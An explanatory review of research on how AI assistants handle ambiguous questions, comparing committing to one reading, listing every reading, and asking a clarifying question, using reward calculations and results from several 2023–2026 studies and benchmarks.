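When a question has two readings, one 70% likely and the other 30%, an assistant that knows both answers is right 70% of the time if it commits to the likelier reading. Covering both readings or asking first always gives the user the right answer, but covering both takes 20 extra words. The table uses the penalties from the experiment and leaves out the few words that every response needs.

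| Response | Readings at 70% and 30% | Readings at 90% and 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to the likelier reading | 70 | 90 |
| Cover both, β = 0.1 | 98 | 98 |
| Cover both, β = 0.7 | 86 | 86 |
| Cover both, β = 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask, α = 2 | 98 | 98 |
| Ask, α = 20 | 80 | 80 |

Covering every reading scores higher than committing to one when the penalty for the extra words is smaller than the gain in accuracy. If two readings have probabilities of 70% and 30%, covering both adds 30 points, so an answer that needs 20 extra words scores higher as long as the penalty is below 1.5 points per word. At 90% and 10%, covering both adds 10 points and the limit falls to 0.5. If asking which reading was meant carries a 20-point penalty, it scores 80, which is better than committing in the first case (70) but worse in the second (90).

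Covering every reading and asking a clarifying question both give every user the right answer, so the probabilities of the readings don't affect the choice between them. Covering is better when the penalty for 20 words is smaller than the penalty for one question. With α at 20, the two penalties are equal when β is 1.

The number of readings matters much more, because each additional reading lengthens the list, while one clarifying question can distinguish any number of them. The rewards below assume equally likely readings, with β at 0.7, α at 20 and 20 words for each reading after the first.

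| Number of readings | Commit | Cover | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 86 | 80 |
| 3 | 33 | 72 | 80 |
| 5 | 20 | 44 | 80 |

With these values, the assistant should cover both readings when there are two and ask which one the user means when there are three or more. The formula is slightly biased toward asking because it doesn't count the words in the clarifying question, which is long when it offers five options.

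Both tables assume that the assistant answers every reading correctly. If it has only a 50% chance of answering the less likely reading correctly, covering both readings when their probabilities are 70% and 30% adds 15 points of accuracy instead of 30. The penalty of 0.7 points per word subtracts 14 points for the list, which leaves a net gain of 1 point.

### Fixed strategies and a trained one

Berant and colleagues tested the strategies on AmbigQA and on PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial reports. In PACIFIC, only the assistant can see the report. When a user asks for the net carrying amount of a company's long-term debt, for example, the assistant may find one figure for 2018 and another for 2019. The researchers had Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, use each strategy on every question. They also trained a copy of it to choose a strategy given the values of α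 and β in its instructions. The table gives the accuracy of each strategy and of the trained copy, before any penalties.

| Strategy | AmbigQA, ambiguous | AmbigQA, unambiguous | PACIFIC, ambiguous | PACIFIC, unambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always commit | 14.3 | 35.6 | 52.3 | 71.5 |
| Always cover | 15.7 | 33.8 | 54.6 | 63.3 |
| Always ask | 16.3 | 31.9 | 62.7 | 68.9 |
| Trained policy | 19.9 | 41.3 | 65.7 | 79.5 |

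Covering did far worse here than in the worked example. It gained only one or two points on ambiguous questions, and it lost eight on PACIFIC's unambiguous questions, even though the simulated user knew which reading to look for. Based on the published averages, covering lengthened answers to ambiguous AmbigQA questions by about 25 words and added 1.3 points of accuracy, so it would be worthwhile only if the penalty per word were less than about 0.05 points. On PACIFIC the limit is about 0.07, and both limits are below the lowest penalty in the experiment.

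The small model's limited knowledge probably explains much of this on AmbigQA, where it had to answer from memory. A list of readings is of little use if most of the answers in it are wrong. On PACIFIC the answers were in the report, and asking gained more than 10 points while covering gained two. Once the user has specified a year, the model has to find only one figure, whereas covering the possible years requires it to find several and label each correctly.

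A clarifying question helps only if it addresses the ambiguity. In one PACIFIC example, a user asked in which year a company's "transition costs and project assets" fell below 100 million, but the report listed that item under two categories. The trained policy generated a question about which category the user meant, then gave the correct year, 2020. The untrained model generated a question about what the user meant by "less than 100 million". The reply didn't resolve the ambiguity, and the model gave an incorrect answer, 2018.

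Berant and colleagues trained the model on simulated conversations. For each question and pair of penalties, they found the strategy that earned the highest average reward across all the readings, then trained the model on the best conversations that used it. Averaging across readings keeps the model from learning to commit to one reading because of a lucky guess. After one round of training, the reward on ambiguous AmbigQA questions was 2.0 with this step and −11.5 without it, though the step made little difference on PACIFIC.

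Only part of the trained policy's lead over always committing comes from choosing better strategies. Training the model just to give direct answers in the right format raised accuracy on the ambiguous questions by 2.1 points on AmbigQA and 5.3 on PACIFIC, which accounts for almost two-fifths of that lead.

The policy responded to changes in the penalties. On AmbigQA it covered several readings in 29% of conversations when the penalty per word was 0.1 points and in 9% when it was 5. It asked a clarifying question in 55% of conversations when there was no penalty for asking and in 18% when the penalty was 20 points. Its choices on individual questions were less reliable. When a change in the per-word penalty made it worthwhile to start or stop covering several readings of an AmbigQA question, the policy made the right switch only 9% of the time, compared with 45% for switches to or from asking.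 The researchers suggest that the original model wrote better clarifying questions than lists, so the policy had better examples of asking to learn from.

### Stronger models that ignore the price

Berant and colleagues also tested two Gemini models on the AmbigQA task, stating the penalties in the instructions without training the models further. Both models are now at least a generation old.

| Model | Accuracy, ambiguous | Reward, ambiguous | Accuracy, unambiguous | Reward, unambiguous |
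|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.0 | −15.4 | 60.9 | 51.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.6 | −19.9 | 60.4 | 28.0 |
| Trained Gemma 2 | 19.9 | 6.6 | 41.3 | 31.4 |

(The last row uses the paper's main results. Its comparison with Gemini misprints the trained model's scores on unambiguous questions and gives 41.3 as the reward.)

The Gemini models know more, so they are more accurate, but they scored lower on ambiguous questions because they lost too many points for using words and asking questions. Gemini 3 Flash covered several readings in 67% of conversations when the penalty per word was lowest, and still did so in 58% when it was 5 points, enough for 20 words to cancel out a perfect answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash responded to the penalty for questions in the wrong direction, asking in 24% of conversations when there was no penalty and in 50% when it was highest.

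The experiment provides limited evidence about real users. A language model played the user, and it never skimmed a list or lost patience with a question. The experiment also weighted all readings equally, which understates the value of committing to one when most people mean the same thing. The penalties are also assumptions, since nobody measured how many points of accuracy a user would give up to avoid reading a word.

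### When the user can correct the answer

The formula assumes that the conversation ends with the assistant's answer. If the user can reply "no, I meant the other one", committing to one reading carries a smaller penalty. In the example with readings at 70% and 30%, asking first always adds a question, while committing to the more likely reading requires a correction only 30% of the time. Committing is then better unless a correction is more than 3.3 times as burdensome as a question.

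Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an assistant that decides before each reply whether to ask a clarifying question or answer at once. It keeps a weighted list of guesses about what the user wants. For a possible question, it simulates the user's reply, updates the guesses and estimates how much its answer would improve. It does the same for answering at once and receiving a correction, then picks the option with the higher net value.

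They tested it with simulated users on CondAmbigQA, the set of ambiguous questions with written conditions. In one version the first answer was final, and in the other the user could correct it. With a small Llama model, allowing corrections reduced the assistant's total number of questions and corrections, because it often answered first and waited to see whether the user would correct it. The totals for the other methods rose. With GPT-5.4-mini, when the first answer was final, methods that asked questions to reduce uncertainty came close to the assistant's accuracy but needed 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

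The argument for answering first depends on the user noticing the mistake. In the second version, the simulated user knew the intended reading and rejected any answer that didn't address it. Someone who asks who ruled France in 1830 and hears "Louis-Philippe" has no reason to object, even if the date they care about is in March. Stating the assumption, as in "at the end of the year, Louis-Philippe", adds only a few words and lets the user see whether the answer needs correcting. Corrections also come too late if the assistant has already deleted a file or sent an email.

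### What people prefer

Real people's preferences are harder to find in this literature than simulated ones. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* includes a small 2023 test in which three annotators compared two ways of handling 100 ambiguous questions from AmbigQA. The assistant either showed the answers to all the readings at once or asked a clarifying question and then showed only the answer that fitted the reply.

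| Result | Clarifying question | Full list | No majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority preference | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| Unanimous preference | 23 questions | 5 questions | |

Annotators who preferred the clarifying question found it concise, interactive and easy to use, while those who preferred the list found it more specific and clearer. The number of readings mattered as the cost model predicts. Annotators unanimously preferred the list only for questions with up to three readings, but they unanimously preferred the clarifying question over both short and long lists.

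The test probably favoured asking a clarifying question. The list repeated a full rewritten question next to each answer, which made it wordier than the paragraph a current model would write. The annotators were also judging other people's questions, so they didn't have to wait through an extra exchange for a fact they wanted quickly. They weren't offered a response that committed to one reading, so the test doesn't show how many would have been content with a single likely answer.

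A larger study shows a side effect of clarifying questions that neither α nor a preference vote measures. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing an apartment or buying a smart lock. The assistant asked half of them two questions about their preferences before answering, and answered the rest immediately. Each person saw three responses, two of which broke a requirement the person had been given. For example, one recommended a lock that would arrive in two weeks when the deadline was one week.

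| | Questions first | Immediate answer |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reviewing each response | 55.0 seconds | 80.7 seconds |
| Responses accepted unchanged | 60% | 46% |
| Correct responses accepted unchanged | 76% | 61% |
| Faulty responses accepted unchanged | 52% | 39% |

People who had answered questions were more satisfied, felt that the assistant understood them better, and checked its work less. They accepted 60% of responses with a fault in the part of the decision that a question had covered, compared with 43% when the fault was elsewhere. Being asked who should install the lock apparently reassured people about the whole installation, including the delivery date.

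Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because the assistant that asked could follow people's preferences, while the other chose between the options at random. But a better match to preferences doesn't justify accepting a response that breaks a stated requirement. The questions also concerned tastes, and no group received a list of alternatives, so the study doesn't show whether people would read a response that covers several readings more carefully than one that follows a clarifying question.

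Covering every reading appears to do better on automatic scores. Saparina and Lapata compared IntentRL, their model trained to list readings with answers, with ACT, a system trained to ask clarifying questions. On Abg-CoQA, IntentRL's answers scored 83.0 for similarity to the reference answers, and ACT's scored 75.1. They take this as a sign that listing the readings at the start can be more effective than asking clarifying questions.

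The comparison is indirect, because the two systems differ in more than strategy. IntentRL started from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and ACT from Zephyr, an older 7-billion-parameter model. ACT also depended on replies from a simulated user, so a vague reply could lower its score. The similarity measure compares the meaning of texts numerically and doesn't count the surplus answers that IntentRL gives to unambiguous questions. In their own experiments, Saparina and Lapata also found that clarifying questions did no better than listing. No real users took part in either comparison, so the results don't contradict the annotators who preferred to be asked.

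The two positions may be closer than they look. Saparina and Lapata limited their lists to five readings and say that clarifying questions may work better when the list would be longer. The two sides disagree mainly about questions with two to five readings, which make up most of the existing datasets.

### What models do unprompted

By default, models mostly commit to one reading. In the tests by Su and Cardie, older models asked for clarification on AmbigQA even less often when they received retrieved passages. The passages mainly made the models more likely to call a question unambiguous, and didn't improve their ability to recognise ambiguous ones. An assistant with a search tool may therefore be more accurate on the reading it picks and less likely to mention other readings.

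Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, tested two 2026 models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They turned 1,142 ambiguous AmbigQA questions into 3,649 conversations, one for each reading. A simulated user could reveal only the details that distinguished the intended reading, either to answer a question or to correct a wrong assumption. A conversation counted as "clean" if the model made no wrong assumptions and asked no repeated or irrelevant questions.

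| Model and instruction | Wrong assumptions per conversation | Repeated questions per conversation | Average length in turns | Clean conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, none | 0.88 | 0.05 | 1.85 | 30.5% |
| GPT-5.4, none | 0.81 | 0.12 | 1.90 | 31.8% |
| GPT-5.4, told to ask if the question is ambiguous | 0.28 | 1.83 | 4.20 | 24.6% |
| GPT-5.4, refined instructions | 0.68 | 0.15 | 2.10 | 39.5% |

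Without instructions, both models usually answered in the first turn. The share of clean conversations is low, but a model that commits to one reading could hardly exceed 31%, because the test counts each question's readings equally and there are 3.2 on average. The researchers found that a model that guessed wrong typically chose the more prominent option, such as the American version of something over the British one, or a film over a radio series.

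Telling GPT-5.4 to ask clarifying questions reduced wrong assumptions by two-thirds but more than doubled the length of the conversations. Much of the extra length was wasted. For example, after a user explained which meaning of "why" they intended, a model might divide that meaning into finer variants and ask again. Final accuracy fell slightly, from 63.5% to 59.8%.

The effect of asking depends on the task. On Ambrosia's database requests, telling the model to ask cut the share of clean conversations from 36.0% to 17.4%. On a set of chart requests, it raised the share from 19.9% to 29.6% and lengthened conversations by only half a turn. A chart request leaves a few well-defined choices open, such as which column goes on which axis, so the model has fewer opportunities to ask something irrelevant.

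Dutta and colleagues had a coding assistant review 600 conversations for recurring mistakes and revise the wording of the plain instructions. The refined instructions did better than the plain ones on all three tasks. GPT-5.4 still made 0.68 wrong assumptions per conversation with the refined instructions, so they moved the model only part of the way from committing to one reading towards asking.

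Dutta and colleagues did not test covering every reading as a separate option. They treat a response with several answers as several assumptions in a row, so a correct list of three readings would look like one good guess and two bad ones. Their results show the drawbacks of asking compared with committing, but not whether a two-sentence answer covering every reading would have ended many of these conversations in the first turn.

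More reasoning doesn't seem to make models ask more clarifying questions. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let GPT-5.4-mini decide whether to ask one, it rarely did at any reasoning effort above "low", and its accuracy didn't improve steadily with more effort. They suggest that the model used the additional reasoning to improve its answer rather than to consider whether it had understood the question.

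### Matching the response to the number of readings

*AQuA* (Jang and Kim, 2026) ties the right response to how ambiguous the question is. Its dataset has 7,200 questions about photographs, split into four equal groups.

| Level | What the photograph contains | Example | Expected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A clearly named target | What food is on the baking tray? | Answer |
| 1 | One prominent object | What toppings are on this? (a hot dog) | Infer the target and answer |
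| 2 | Two or three prominent objects | What is this player doing? (two baseball players) | List the answers |
| 3 | Five or more prominent objects | What shape is this furniture? (a furnished room) | Ask |

Whether an object counts as prominent depends on a formula that gives 70% of the weight to its share of the picture and 30% to its position relative to the centre. Photographs with four prominent objects fall between the last two levels, so the dataset leaves out some of the hardest choices.

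To check whether people would respond the same way, Jang and Kim had three annotators choose a strategy for each of 200 questions. The majority chose the expected response for all 50 questions at level 0, 48 of 50 at level 1, and 32 of 50 at each of levels 2 and 3. People therefore agree closely about when to answer directly but much less about whether to list or ask, especially with three or four possible targets. This fits the cost model, where listing and asking earn similar rewards for two or three readings and the better choice depends on the user's patience.

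Older frontier models rarely listed multiple answers or asked for clarification. GPT-5 listed the answers for 0.3% of level 2 questions and asked for clarification on 0.8% of level 3 questions. Instructions that described the four strategies raised these figures only to 10.7% and 4.8%. With the same instructions, Gemini 2.5 Flash asked for clarification on 30.1% of level 3 questions. After training on AQuA, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model chose the expected response on 82.2% of level 2 questions and 86.3% of level 3 questions.

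However, AQuA's overall scores, 22.9% for GPT-5 and 86.3% for the trained Qwen model, exaggerate the difference. GPT-5 scored only 0.7% at level 1, where the expected response is also a direct answer. The reference answers at that level first explain what "this" refers to, and the grader apparently counted a plain answer as the wrong strategy. A user who asks about the toppings on a hot dog would probably be satisfied with a plain answer. The figures for levels 2 and 3 are better evidence of the problem.

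It is easier to get a model to list the possible readings or ask which one is meant than to get it to do so only when a question is ambiguous. *AMBISTEER* (Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models of about 8 billion parameters, combining an instruction to list or ask with steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity to push its behavior in one direction. The models then listed or asked on 86.4% of ambiguous questions, but also on 66.3% of clear ones.

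The researchers next trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal activity whether a question was ambiguous. If it was, they steered the model towards listing several answers or asking for clarification, and otherwise they steered it away from both. The models listed or asked on 73.6% of ambiguous questions and 17.0% of clear ones, and the share of questions they handled appropriately rose from 59.0% to 77.0%. In a human check of 50 ambiguous questions per model, 9 to 16 responses per model appropriately listed several answers but still described something in the photograph incorrectly.

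The 77.0% comes from a test in which half the questions were ambiguous. If only one question in ten were ambiguous and the models behaved as before, the version with the classifier would respond appropriately about 82% of the time, compared with 90% for a model that always answered directly. The classifier version does better only when more than about 19% of questions are ambiguous. This calculation treats an unnecessary list and a missed reading as equally bad, so a developer who considers a missed reading worse would want the model to list or ask even when the share of ambiguous questions is somewhat lower.
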